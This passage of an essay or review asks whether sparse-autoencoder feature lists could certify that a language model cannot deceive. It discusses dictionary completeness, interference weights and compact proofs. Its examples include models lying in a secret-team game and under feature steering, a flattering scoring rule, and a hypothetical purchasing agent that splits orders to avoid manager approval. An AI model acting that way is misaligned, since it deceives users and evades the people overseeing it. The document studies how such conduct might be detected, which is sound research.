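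Whether a concept had an entry depended mostly on how often it came up in the training text. In each dictionary, a concept had an even chance of an entry if its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of entries in use, which for the largest dictionary is a little less than once in 12 million tokens. A concept that comes up once in a billion tokens would need about a billion entries in use, roughly 80 times as many. Templeton and colleagues thought it quite likely that they were "orders of magnitude short" of finding all the features, and they had no estimate of the total. They expected finding every feature in every layer by their method to take much more computing power than training the model took.

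A dictionary can capture a concept without having an entry for it. It might have no entry for New York City, for example, but have entries for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state", which together identify it. The reconstruction could then still carry the information that the model's later layers use. But inspectors reading the list would not find New York City, and they could miss a dangerous concept in the same way.

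A month later, OpenAI published results for GPT-4. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) described a dictionary with 16 million entries, trained on activations from 40 billion tokens. On a common measure, substituting the dictionary's reconstruction for the activations avoided 98.2% of the increase in loss caused by setting them to zero. But setting the activations to zero raises the loss so much that even a poor dictionary scores well. If a model's loss is normally 2 and rises to 12 with zeros, for example, a score of 98.2% means a loss of 2.18, which is a large increase for a language model.

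Gao and colleagues therefore preferred to measure the damage as lost training compute. With the dictionary substituted, GPT-4 performed about as well as a model trained with 10% of the computing power used to train GPT-4. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT-4* suggests that a full map of the concepts in a leading model may need billions or trillions of features.

These results undermine different premises depending on how a feature is defined. If features are whatever the model uses, the missing boroughs suggest that the list omits some of them, which would make premise 2 false. If features are the dictionary's entries, premise 2 is unaffected, but GPT-4's lost performance shows that premise 3 is false.

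### Would a larger dictionary be complete?

The reconstruction error fell steadily as Gao and colleagues added entries. However, a formula in which the error eventually levels off fitted their results much better than one in which it falls to zero. For GPT-4 dictionaries with 128 entries active at a time, the formula levels off at

$$\exp(-1.32 - 0.085\ln 128) \approx 0.18,$$

or 18% of the variance, however many entries the dictionary has. This is an extrapolation, and the figure falls slightly if more entries can be active at once. Gao and colleagues suggested that activations may contain other kinds of structure, or simply noise, that autoencoders find much harder to model.

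Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, examined this leftover part in Gemma and Llama models. They could predict about half of the dictionaries' error by applying a linear formula to the original activations, though the share ranged from 15% to 72% across dictionaries. The predictable part shrank as dictionaries grew, so they suspect it contains features the dictionaries have yet to learn. In the middle layers, the unpredictable part stayed about the same size across a wide range of dictionary sizes when the number of active entries was held fixed.

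The part of the error that doesn't shrink isn't harmless noise, because it affected the model's predictions in proportion to its size. When Engels and colleagues trained new autoencoders on it, the entries were less interpretable than those from the predictable part. Large dictionaries were also mostly inaccurate on the same tokens as small ones. These results suggest that making the same kind of dictionary larger won't make premise 3 true. Using the output of dictionaries from earlier in the network reduced the unpredictable part somewhat but didn't eliminate it.

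### Figures from 2025 and 2026

Newer autoencoders are still incomplete. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders for every layer of two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models. In the smaller model, those for the residual stream and the feed-forward layers preserved most of the model's performance in the first two layers, did much worse in the next few, and gradually improved in later layers. Those for attention did worse overall, and increasing their dictionary size from 16,000 to 65,000 entries made their results less stable.

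The Qwen3 results also show that variance explained is a poor guide to what the model has lost. When He and colleagues allowed 160 active entries instead of 80, the share of variance explained hardly changed, but the model's predictions generally improved. They tested the dictionaries on the same kind of educational web text the dictionaries were trained on, so their figures don't cover jailbreaks or the other unusual prompts that matter most for safety.

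The best recent figures come from neurons and from the weight components that Bushnaq and colleagues published in 2026. Their components matched the model at 82% of its training. This isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's 10%, because the model was far smaller than GPT-4 and the two percentages measure training differently. But a list of neurons, or of weight components plus the remainder, satisfies premise 3 for the parts of the model that it covers, which no sparse autoencoder has done.

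### How many features fit into a 1% error?

Suppose someone trained a dictionary with a reconstruction error of only 1% of the variance, far lower than the errors in Claude 3 Sonnet. That 1% could still contain a great many features, because a rare feature adds very little to the total. For example, suppose a feature is active on one token in 100,000 and accounts for 1% of the activation vector's squared length when it is active. Its share of the variance is roughly

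$$\frac{1}{100{,}000}\times\frac{1}{100} = \frac{1}{10{,}000{,}000}.$$

If the contributions of different features simply add up, a 1% error has room for

$$\frac{0.01}{0.0000001} = 100{,}000$$

missing features like this one. Reducing the error to 0.1% would still leave room for 10,000, and an error of 35% has room for 3.5 million.

These figures are upper limits. The error might consist mostly of noise, or of listed features that the dictionary rebuilds badly. The score doesn't separate these cases, so a low error isn't good evidence for premise 2. It is even weaker evidence about very rare features. A 1% error could include a billion features that are each active on only one token in a billion. A feature that never activates in the test data, such as one that detects an attacker's secret trigger phrase, adds nothing to the error.

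A feature this rare has little effect on the model's average performance, which is why training an autoencoder on ordinary text gives such features so little weight. But the harm a feature can do needn't depend on how often it is active. Instructions for making a nerve agent are a tiny fraction of web text, and a safety inspector would care about them more than about almost anything else in it.

Researchers can partly correct for this. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, mentions methods that find more rare concepts by training on specially chosen text or by giving more weight to examples that the dictionary rebuilds badly. Choosing the text works well for dangers that somebody has already thought of. Reweighting could also reveal unexpected dangers, but only if they occur in the data.

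### How entries divide as a dictionary grows

A dictionary with no reconstruction error can still list the wrong features, as the coloured shapes example showed. We therefore have to judge correctness from the entries themselves, for example by comparing dictionaries of different sizes.

Anthropic's smallest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had one entry for San Francisco. The next had two, and the largest had eleven, each for something more specific. Researchers call this feature splitting. The larger dictionaries also had a group of entries about earthquakes that resembled nothing in the corresponding part of the smallest one, so some of the growth came from finding new features. Leask and colleagues separated the two effects in other models by moving entries from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. Some entries improved the smaller dictionary's reconstruction, which showed that it had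 been missing information, while others duplicated information that its existing entries already captured.

Splitting makes it unclear whether Claude 3 Sonnet has one San Francisco feature, eleven, or some other number, and premise 1 requires an answer. This wouldn't matter if all the candidates were harmless, but it still makes a growing list weak evidence of progress towards a complete one. When Cunningham and colleagues varied how sparse their dictionaries were, they found only a smooth trade-off between sparsity and accuracy, whereas a single right level of detail might have stood out. They took this as some evidence that there is no single correct way to divide up the activations, but thought that confirming it would require many more experiments.

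Absorption is worse for inspectors, because it can make a correct-looking label misleading. Chanin and colleagues studied it with the first letters of words, which anyone can check. In one Gemma dictionary, an entry that seemed to detect words starting with S failed to fire on "short", because a separate entry for "short" fired instead. Training encourages this for the same reason that it encourages an entry for red squares. Without absorption, "short" needs two active entries, one for its first letter and one for the word, but it needs only one if the entry for the word also carries the information about the first letter.

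An entry might fire on most kinds of deception but not on forged invoices, because those have their own entry. An inspector who labels the general entry "deception" might see that it is inactive while the model writes a forged invoice, and wrongly conclude that no deception was involved. This damages premise 4, since the label "deception" wrongly implies that the entry covers forged invoices, and the label on the forged-invoice entry may not mention deception. Lamsiyah and colleagues likewise warn against treating an inactive entry as proof that the information is absent.

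Newer designs have reduced absorption without removing it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes autoencoders that must rebuild the activations at several dictionary sizes at once. The small dictionaries have too few entries for every special case, which favors keeping general features intact. Bussmann and colleagues reported in 2025 that these "Matryoshka" autoencoders showed less absorption but reconstructed the activations slightly less accurately. Using a different design, He and colleagues still named splitting and absorption in 2026 as possible reasons for the unstable results of their larger attention dictionaries.

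Leask and colleagues also showed that many entries aren't basic units. They trained a second autoencoder on the entries of the first, treating each entry's direction as an activation vector. It broke an entry for Einstein into parts they could interpret as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". This counts against premise 1 if features have to be indivisible. But it doesn't show that the parts are the model's real features, because the model may well store facts about Einstein that don't follow from his being a famous German scientist. Leask and colleagues didn't offer a fix, and suggested choosing whatever dictionary size suits the task. That is sensible for research, but anyone certifying a model would also have to explain why a dictionary of that size was detailed enough to reveal every danger.

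### Dividing a circle without end

Splitting might never stop for features that vary continuously, such as the circle that some models use for the days of the week. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained small autoencoders on points around a circle. Autoencoders with 4, 8 or 24 entries divided the circle into arcs, with entries for each, and the arcs were smaller when there were more entries. Each extra entry reduced the training loss a little, until there were dozens. A dictionary of limited size might therefore use its entries for a common circle instead of for rare features.

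How serious this is depends on two rates. Suppose the $i$-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and giving $n$ entries to a feature reduces its loss in proportion to $n^{-\beta}$. If $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$, the number of features $D$ that a dictionary with $N$ entries finds is

$$D(N) \propto N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, the exponent is 0.7, so ten times as many entries yield only about five times as many features. In one simulation, a dictionary with 100 million entries contained only 3 million features because a single feature of this kind took up so many entries.

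Michaud and colleagues don't know whether real dictionaries behave like this. Entries in some Gemma dictionaries suggest an $\alpha$ of about 0.5 to 0.7, and experiments with six- to eight-dimensional spheres gave a $\beta$ of roughly 0.05. Together, these values would suggest that real dictionaries do behave this way. But all the points on those spheres were equally far from the centre, which amounts to assuming that the feature is always equally strong. When they let the strength vary, which is more realistic, autoencoders stopped at about two entries per dimension, or four for a circle. They also looked for clusters of nearly parallel entries in Gemma dictionaries and found few.

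If tiling does occur, it undermines premise 2, because a dictionary could have many more entries than there are features and still miss most of the rare ones. It also undermines premise 1, because an arc of the circle isn't the unit the model uses. Goodfire's *Can SAEs capture neural geometry* offers a partial solution. Each entry covers only part of a curved shape, but a group of entries can be enough to reconstruct the whole. Someone still has to work out which entries belong together, and grouping them doesn't recover rare features that the dictionary missed.

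### Tests in which researchers know the answer

With artificial data, researchers can put the features in themselves and count how many the autoencoder finds. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) reports 200 training runs on data with 256 known features. A feature counted as found if its cosine similarity to some dictionary entry was above 0.95. No run found all 256 features, and 156 runs found none. The best combination of settings found an average of 3.6%, or about nine features. Yet the reconstruction error, the usual measure of quality, was close to its minimum. The dictionaries rebuilt the data by using about ten times as many entries at once as there were active features.

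Other experiments have gone much better. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe one with 128 known features, in which an autoencoder recovered 98.4% of them with 20 active entries but only 23.4% with 50. Another method, which relies on assumptions about how often features occur, recovered 100% when the assumptions covered the true frequencies and 3.9% when they didn't.

So autoencoders can find the right features, at least in simple artificial data, if the experimenter chooses the right settings. For a real model, nobody knows how many features are active at once or how often each occurs, and a low reconstruction error doesn't show that a guess is correct. This weakens the case for premise 1 in any real dictionary. Paulo and Belrose (2025), cited in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), found that two autoencoders can even learn different features from the same data.

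### Dictionaries of networks that have learned nothing

Researchers often cite interpretability scores as evidence for their dictionaries. These scores measure how well a written description of an entry predicts when that entry is active. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether such scores show that a dictionary captures something the model learned. They replaced the weights of Pythia models with random numbers, trained autoencoders on the activations of the resulting networks, and had a language model describe the entries.

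In many settings, the random networks' entries scored about as well as those of the trained models. In Pythia-6.9B, the largest model tested, the scores overlapped. The scores fell almost to chance in a control where every occurrence of a token got a new random vector, so the test wasn't just too easy. One likely explanation for the similar scores is that a random network still passes on information about its input. If the word "bridge" always enters as the same vector, an autoencoder can find an entry for "bridge" several layers later, even though the network's weights encode nothing about bridges.

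Trained and random networks still differed, and the gap was wider in the smaller models. In the later layers of trained models, dictionary entries responded to a greater variety of tokens, as one would expect if they represented more abstract ideas. The random networks' entries mostly continued to respond to only one or a few tokens. Dictionaries for trained models therefore seem to contain learned features, but a good average score isn't enough to show this.

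This result undermines the evidence for premise 1, that the entries are the units the model computes with. It barely affects premise 4, since an entry labeled "bridge" may really detect that word in either network. Heap and colleagues recommend routine comparisons with random networks and better measures of abstractness. These would show researchers when a score is uninformative, but they wouldn't make the dictionary more correct.

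### Features of the data or features of the model?

Chughtai and Bushnaq argued in *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* that the problem is general. Activations inherit patterns from the data, some of which the model may not use. A dictionary trained only on activations is therefore likely to find "features of the activations" instead of the features in the model's computation.

A commenter on the post gave the simple example of a model whose activations lie along a complicated curve in two dimensions, and whose next layer only rotates them. The layer rotates every point in the same way, whether or not it lies on the curve. But an autoencoder would divide the curve into many segments, either before or after the rotation, and list features that play no part in what the layer does.

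A dictionary can also miss distinctions the model makes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that if two features always occur together in the data, no method based on reconstruction alone can reliably separate them without further assumptions. For example, if every text about a certain poison in the dataset is also a safety warning, one entry may cover both. Yet the model might represent them separately and behave quite differently when a text mentions the poison without a warning.

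Researchers can test each entry in a feature list by changing it and observing what the model does. This provides some evidence that the model uses the entry, but a direction that is merely close to one of the model's features will also affect the output. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a more misleading case, in which an intervention changed a model's answer through a route that the model wasn't using before. The direction had one part that tracked the concept but had no effect on the output, and another that affected the output but was normally inactive, and changing both together connected them artificially.

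Another commenter doubted that the distinction matters much, because a dictionary may still find the right features, even if it divides them up differently from how the model does. The reply was that this defence would apply equally to the raw activations, and that working out the model's features from its later computation "is the whole job". The commenter answered that concepts are much harder to read off the raw activations, and that the aim is to translate the model's computation into concepts people understand. Knowing that a model represents "red" and "square" is useful for this even if the dictionary divides them up differently. This is a good point about research, where a rough translation is much better than none, but a certificate's verdict can depend on how the features are divided.

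The thread also clarified that an autoencoder learns either a combination such as "red square" or the separate attributes, whichever gives the sparser description. The model may compute with the other one, and activations from a single layer can't show which it uses.

This is not a "knockdown" argument, as was acknowledged in reply to a commenter, but it gives a reason to doubt premise 1 for every dictionary trained on activations alone, even one with no reconstruction error. Crosscoders, which learn a shared dictionary for several layers, and transcoders take more of the model's structure into account, but Chughtai and Bushnaq think the basic versions have similar problems. Bushnaq's later work on weight components tries to fix these problems more directly, though so far only for small language models.

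## Would a complete and correct list show that a model is safe?

Suppose researchers solved all these problems. Their list would contain every unit the model computes with, everything the model does would run through those units, and every label would be right. Premises 1 to 4 of the certificate would then be true, but the conclusion would still depend on premise 5, that the behaviour can't occur if no listed feature is dangerous, or if no dangerous feature takes part in the relevant circuits.

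### Knowing about lies and telling them

Even a harmless model has to represent deception, as Elhage and colleagues pointed out in 2022. *Scaling Monosemanticity* distinguishes between knowing about lies, being able to lie, and lying, and a feature for deception is evidence only that the model knows about lies. When Claude 3 Sonnet was asked about itself, features for destructive AI and for ghosts became active. The paper warns against reading malice into this, because a model might use a feature for harmful AI to explain that its training made it harmless.

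Changing a feature's activation gives stronger evidence. When the team fixed a feature for secrecy at five times its observed maximum, Claude planned to lie to the user. The feature can therefore lead to lying, but the experiment doesn't show that it does at ordinary strengths. In another test, the team asked Claude to forget a word. Claude claimed it had, although a transformer can't forget a word on request. It admitted the truth when they turned up either a feature for internal conflicts and dilemmas or one for openness and honesty. An inspector searching the list for dangerous entries would probably have passed over both features.

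DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *The Secret Agenda*, looked for deception features in models that were lying. They gave 38 models the transcript of a party game in which the model secretly leads one team and the other players demand to know its side. All 38 lied at least once. In a published dictionary for one of Google's Gemma models, the features labelled "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" were inactive during most of the lies. The team also turned more than 100 deception-related features up and down in a Llama model, and it kept lying, although turning down a feature for bananas did stop it from mentioning bananas.

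These results are preliminary, with as few as two trials for some models. The dictionaries were also neither complete nor correct, so a perfect list might have included the features responsible. *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (2026) chose features by their effects instead of their labels. It counted a response as deceptive if the model didn't reveal a secret key, then added or subtracted five times a feature's activation and kept the feature if the response flipped. This produced 112 "deception features", but some of them may have little to do with deception, since a model can withhold a key for other reasons.

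Even with perfect labels, inspectors would need to know how the features are connected. Imagine two models with the same two features. One feature, $p$, is 1 when a statement would please the user, and the other, $f$, is 1 when the statement is false. Each model makes the statement if its score is above zero:

$$\text{honest model: } p - 2f \qquad\qquad \text{flatterer: } p - 0.5f.$$

For a pleasing falsehood, the honest model's score is $-1$ and the flatterer's is $0.5$, so only the flatterer outputs it. The two models have the same list of features with the same labels, but differ in one weight. Goel, Kauvar and Turner report in the May 2026 *Circuits Updates* that a feature's downstream connections predict whether changing it will steer a real model's behaviour.

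Checking the connections between features is a much bigger task than checking the features. If one layer has a million features and the next has another million, there are a trillion possible connections between them.

### Harmless parts of a harmful plan

Suppose a company uses a model to buy supplies, and a manager must approve any order above \$10,000. In training, the model has learned to find out what slows a task down, look for a quicker way, and divide large jobs into small ones. Someone asks it to buy \$36,000 of equipment quickly. It places four orders of \$9,000, and no manager sees any of them.

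Every habit behind this plan is useful, and a model without them would be much worse at its job. The plan requires only the information that orders above \$10,000 take longer. If the model had instead represented "avoid the manager", a complete list would include that feature and an inspector could flag it. The plan is harmful because the company doesn't review small orders, and a capable model can use facts like that without having any feature for deceit.

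Real deception may be similar. In *A problem to solve before building a deception detector*, Angelou and Smith break strategic deception down into the abilities it probably requires. The model must have a picture of the world, itself and the user's state of mind, and be able to pursue a goal over time and hide some of its reasoning. A good tutor needs most of these abilities too, because it has to work out what a student believes, plan several lessons ahead, and sometimes hold back the answer.

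Inspectors could respond by checking combinations of features. For a list of one million entries, the numbers of pairs and triples are

$$\binom{10^6}{2} \approx 5\times 10^{11} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \binom{10^6}{3} \approx 1.7\times 10^{17}.$$

At a million checks per second, checking every pair would take about six days, and checking every triple would take about 5,300 years. Even checking every triple wouldn't be enough, because the purchasing plan combines four things, three habits and a fact about approval times.

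Most combinations never arise, which reduces the number to check. In the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries, fewer than 300 entries were active on an average token, and 300 entries form only 44,850 pairs. Inspectors could examine the combinations they observe, but their findings would then depend on their choice of test inputs, and the list was supposed to remove that dependence. A plan can also develop over hundreds of tokens, with its parts active at different times.

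### Knowledge that no entry states

The philosopher Daniel Dennett once heard a programmer criticise a rival's chess program by saying, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful because an opponent could usually count on chasing that queen around the board. Yet the program contained no explicit rule to bring the queen out early.

Dennett called this kind of knowledge tacit. Spitzer (2016), in *Tacit Representations and Artificial Intelligence*, explains the term with Dennett's example of a pocket calculator. The calculator's circuits work in a way that conforms to arithmetic, so it can add 2 + 2 without looking up a stored rule. An explicit representation, by contrast, is something a system stores and uses, such as an entry in a lookup table.

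Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, describes two ways the chess program could have come to bring its queen out early. It may consider its least valuable pieces first and move on to more valuable ones when it finds no good move. If it also favours aggressive moves, it will soon reach the queen, because such moves are hard to make early in the game. Alternatively, the program may use poor tactics for controlling the centre, which good opponents can exploit to draw the queen out. In the second case, half of the explanation is how the opponents play, so someone who inspected the program without knowing anything about opponents couldn't discover the habit.

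A language model could mislead people in the same way. Suppose a model working as a sales assistant describes a product's strengths first and stops when the customer seems satisfied. Customers who are easily satisfied won't hear about the drawbacks, even though the model has no feature for concealing them. Angelou and Smith give the further example of a chess machine that chooses between moves by searching through the possible continuations. The search as a whole leads the machine to the better move, but no single part of the search contains the fact that the move is better.

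Whether this is a serious problem for language models depends partly on an old dispute about minds. According to *On Being Inexplicit* (Chandler, 2000), Dennett denied that beliefs and desires must be internal states that help cause behaviour. The philosopher Jerry Fodor held that thinking takes place in a mental language made up of representations. If a model worked as Fodor described, inspectors could reasonably expect to find an entry in the list for an intention to deceive.

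There is some evidence that a model's states can have simple counterparts inside it. For example, researchers have found a single direction that reliably makes a model refuse a request. A commenter on Angelou and Smith's post cited this finding and worried about "the perfect being the enemy of the good", since interpretability tools can already detect some cases in which a model says something it doesn't believe. Smith agreed that some states may have a simple counterpart, but objected to plans that depend on all of them having one, as a feature-by-feature certificate would.

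Someone with a complete list could find tacit knowledge in it. A complete list of a calculator's mechanisms would include the circuit that adds, and an engineer would recognise it by working out how the parts operate together, not by reading the label on each transistor.

### Entries whose role changes

A correct label describes what a feature represents, but the model may use the same feature differently in different contexts. *Scaling Monosemanticity* examined how Claude 3 Sonnet names the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. Switching off the features for California and the Los Angeles Lakers had a large effect on the answer. For a question about the main rival of Bryant's team, the Lakers feature still mattered but the California feature had little effect.

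How strongly a feature activated wasn't a good guide to its importance either. In the first question, the Lakers feature was the 70th most active and the California feature the 97th. Of the ten most active features, only three were among the ten whose removal had the largest effect. An inspector who saw that a strongly active feature had a harmless role, or that a weakly active one had no role, could easily be wrong about that feature's role in another prompt.

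Features may also respond to inputs unlike any that researchers used to label them. The team trained its dictionaries only on text, but many features also responded to images. One feature that responds to discussions of backdoors in software also responds to pictures of hidden cameras and of jewellery with a concealed USB drive. This is encouraging, because the feature kept roughly the same meaning on a new kind of input. But the team wrote that interpretability can support a safety case only if the analysis as a whole remains valid on unfamiliar inputs.

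### Connections that serve no purpose

Superposition affects connections as well as features, which complicates reading a feature's connections from the model's weights. Inspectors might try this if a feature's role depends on its connections, because the weights don't change with the prompt and so seem well suited to a claim about every input.

Suppose a network stores five features in two dimensions, with their directions $W_1$ to $W_5$ spaced evenly around a circle, 72° apart. The next layer should simply copy each feature. It reads feature $i$ along $W_i$, so the weight from feature $j$ to the copy of feature $i$ is

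$$U_{ij} = W_i\cdot W_j = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } i=j,\\ \cos 72^\circ \approx 0.31 & \text{for neighbours},\\ \cos 144^\circ \approx -0.81 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Each feature should affect only its own copy, but it also has a connection to each of the other four, because five directions can't all be at right angles in two dimensions. Researchers call these connections interference weights. Someone who knew all five features perfectly, but didn't know the layer's purpose, might read the weights and conclude that the layer computes some relationship between the features.

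In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) trained pairs of small networks on the same task from different random starting points. The weights the task required matched within each pair, but the interference weights didn't. This comparison works well in toy models with known features but is harder to use on a large language model, which would have to be trained twice.

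Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, then found interference weights in a real but very small transformer, with one layer and 2.9 million parameters. They listed every direct connection between its tokens, text positions, features and possible outputs, about 331 million weights in all. They measured each weight's effectiveness, which is how much it changes the model's output probabilities, and its helpfulness, which is how much the model's loss rises when they remove it. A "harmful" weight here is one that makes predictions worse on average, not one that endangers people.

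In one example, the model completes the word "ACETYLCHOLINE" by predicting "E" after "IN". The largest weight from the token "IN" to any output promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so whenever this weight has an effect, it makes the prediction worse. The example is persuasive because both ends of the connection are tokens, so a badly defined feature can't be the cause. When Turner and colleagues ranked the weights from "IN" by effectiveness instead of size, "utions" fell far down and "E" rose to second place.

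Large weights can also mislead in other ways. One feature activates on line breaks in code, but its largest positive incoming weights come from the token's position in the text. Position information arriving through attention almost exactly cancels these inputs. The feature's activation depends instead on whether the surrounding text is code, and on a set of negative weights that keep it from firing on other kinds of blank space.

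Across the whole model, helpful and harmful weights occurred at every size, so discarding the small weights wouldn't isolate the real circuits. Effectiveness was a better guide than size. Removing the least effective 70% of weights raised the loss by only about 0.01, which makes the correct next token about 1% less likely on average. The most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful, but those of middling effectiveness were a mix of helpful and harmful.

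A great many connections remained. Nearly half of a random sample of weights were helpful on average. Turner and colleagues estimate that preserving 90% of the total helpfulness would take 2.43% of the weights, or about 8 million, and preserving 99% would take 13.6%, or about 45 million. The model itself has only 2.9 million parameters. Turner and colleagues suspect that better units would allow a much shorter description. They also say that their measures don't scale easily to the largest models.

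Inspectors certifying a model need to know whether they can ignore interference weights. Olah and colleagues think alignment researchers probably can, though they say the claim "warrants serious scrutiny". They reason that interference is essentially noise, which training would remove if the model had more room. Deliberate deception would presumably depend on weights that training had a reason to create. But interference weights are still part of the model, and one hypothesis is that they help explain adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail. Turner and colleagues measured effectiveness on ordinary training text. A weight that has no effect on that text could matter on an input built to exploit it, and a certificate for every input would have to cover that case.

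### How defenders can make the check smaller

A long list would be much quicker to check if its features fell into the families Olah hoped for, whose members differ in only a few variables. Some language models appear to have neurons for "token X in language Y". If a model had such neurons for 10,000 tokens in 100 languages, they would take up a million entries, but one sentence would describe them all. Connections in image models also follow regular patterns across families, which could shorten the list of connections in the same way.

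Families would also reduce the number of combinations to check, because inspectors could examine how two families interact instead of examining every pair of members. But they could miss an exception, such as one member of a large family with an extra connection to something dangerous. A computer could search for members that depart from the family's pattern, but interference would make many harmless members depart from it slightly. Most of the evidence for families comes from image models, although Olah expects language models to have them too.

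Another reply is to check only the circuits behind a few critical actions, such as transferring money or deleting files. An inspector could work backwards from the action. If a million features connect directly to it, the first step would involve examining a million connections instead of a trillion. Researchers at Anthropic already trace circuits for single prompts with attribution graphs, which show how the active features led to a particular output. They developed these graphs largely to avoid interference weights, because a graph leaves out connections that had no effect on that prompt. Those connections could affect the output on another prompt, so a graph for one prompt can't establish how the model will behave on the next.

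This approach suits actions that are dangerous in themselves. It would be less useful for the purchasing model, because placing a \$9,000 order is what the company wants it to do. It would be even less useful for lying, because a lie is made of ordinary words, so there is no special "lie" output to work backwards from.

Defenders can also narrow the claim, as Elhage and colleagues did in their 2022 footnote, and certify only that the deception features take no part in certain named circuits. This is the most promising version, and it would be useful even if the model could still deceive in other ways. For example, a bank might well want to know that a model's representation of "the customer won't notice" has no influence on the fees it charges.

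Interference makes it hard to establish the claim that a feature "takes no part". If nearly every feature has a small connection to nearly every other, the claim has to mean that the effect is too small to matter on any input. But 10,000 unwanted connections that each raise a score by 0.001 can together raise it by 10, so the inspectors would need a limit on the total as well as on each connection.

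### What a better definition would settle

With a better definition of a feature, inspectors would know what to list. Defining features by what the model does with them would settle some of the cases above. A combination with its own mechanism would get an entry, and an entry with two separate roles might be split in two. The right units might also have fewer connections, as Turner and colleagues hope, which would make the circuits easier to read.

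A complete and correct list wouldn't tell inspectors what the units do together. Programmers have the same problem with ordinary software. Source code is a complete and correct list of a program's instructions, each with an exact definition, yet serious flaws in it can go unnoticed for years. Programmers can prove that some programs are free of certain faults, but each proof takes further work and needs a precise statement of what the program must never do.

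Such a statement is hard to write for deception. Angelou and Smith doubt that anyone can define strategic deception without referring to what the model believes about its actions and about other people's minds. Inspectors would have to translate those beliefs into features and connections, and the definition of a feature doesn't specify how to do this. For the purchasing model, they would also need the company's approval rules, which a list of the model's features need not include.

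## Can a guarantee be given when part of the model remains unexplained?

Engineers can certify a bridge without finding every flaw in its steel. They work out the most harm the undiscovered flaws could do and build in a margin to cover it. Researchers could similarly certify a neural network without premise 2, that the list contains every feature, if they had another way to rule out danger from the parts they hadn't explained.

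### Assuming the worst about the unexplained part

Suppose a model produces a harmful output only when a certain score is above zero, and researchers have explained part of the computation behind that score. For an input $x$, the score is

$$s(x) = e(x) + r(x),$$

where $e$ is the explained part and $r$ is the rest. If they can prove that $e(x)$ is never above $-3$ and $r(x)$ is never above 2, the score can't rise above $-1$, so the harmful output never occurs. Nobody has to decide whether $r$ contains features. But the limit on $r$ must hold for every input, and the reconstruction errors that researchers usually report are only averages.

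In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proved lower limits on the accuracy of networks small enough to check completely. They trained 151 one-layer transformers, each with about 8,300 weights, to name the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63, and calculated the limits from each network's weights. The simplest proof runs the network on all $64^4$ possible inputs, about 16.8 million. It gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of the network, but it takes a great deal of calculation.

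To shorten the proof, Gross and colleagues worked out what the networks do. A network gives larger numbers more attention, by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up, and copies whatever it attends to. This let them prove that a network handles an input correctly if it handles certain simpler sequences correctly, none of which has more than three distinct numbers. The new proof took about four million times fewer operations than the original. For still shorter proofs, they replaced parts of the network with simple approximations and assumed that whatever the approximations left out would have the worst possible effect.

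| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | about 141 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only the simpler sequences | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also treat some parts of the network separately | about 2 million | 70.2% |
| Also use simple approximations for two of the parts | about 2 million | 61.0% |
| Use the cheapest method of bounding what those approximations omit | about 2 million | 28.3% |

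The networks were equally accurate throughout, so the percentages fell only because Gross and colleagues could prove less. Some of the loss came from combining worst cases that can't occur together. When two parts of the calculation depend on the same number, bounding them separately may combine a worst case in which that number is 5 with one in which it is 60. A technique that reduces this problem raised the figure from 34.9% to the 70.2% in the table.

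A harder problem was that small errors add up. If a calculation contains 100 unexplained errors of size 0.1 with random signs, they will mostly cancel and leave a total of about 1. Without an explanation of why they cancel, a proof has to allow for a total of 10. When Gross and colleagues approximated several matrices and assumed the worst about how the errors combined, their limit on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof showed nothing useful. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel. This would be a serious obstacle in a large model, where errors can build up over dozens of layers.

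These proofs don't need a definition of a feature, because they remain valid even if the explanation behind them is wrong. A bad explanation only weakens the limit or lengthens the calculation. But the proofs need an exact statement of what the model should do, which is easy to write for "name the largest number" but not for "don't deceive the user". A limit on average accuracy is also much weaker than a guarantee about every input. Even the 95.3% result allows nearly 800,000 wrong answers among the 16.8 million inputs.

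Two later projects extended the method to other small networks. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studied a network that adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by 59. It has a feed-forward layer, which the first networks lacked. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues found that each neuron in effect computes the area of a thin rectangle under a curve, so the whole layer approximates an integral. This let them put an upper limit on the layer's error without running every input. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) studied networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. Its proofs ran three times faster than checking every input and proved at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks.

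Wu and colleagues also used their proofs to judge two earlier, conflicting explanations of the same kind of network. Neither explanation gave a useful limit on accuracy, so both were probably incomplete. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) also presents compact proofs mainly as a way to grade explanations. For now, compact proofs seem better suited to this than to certifying models.

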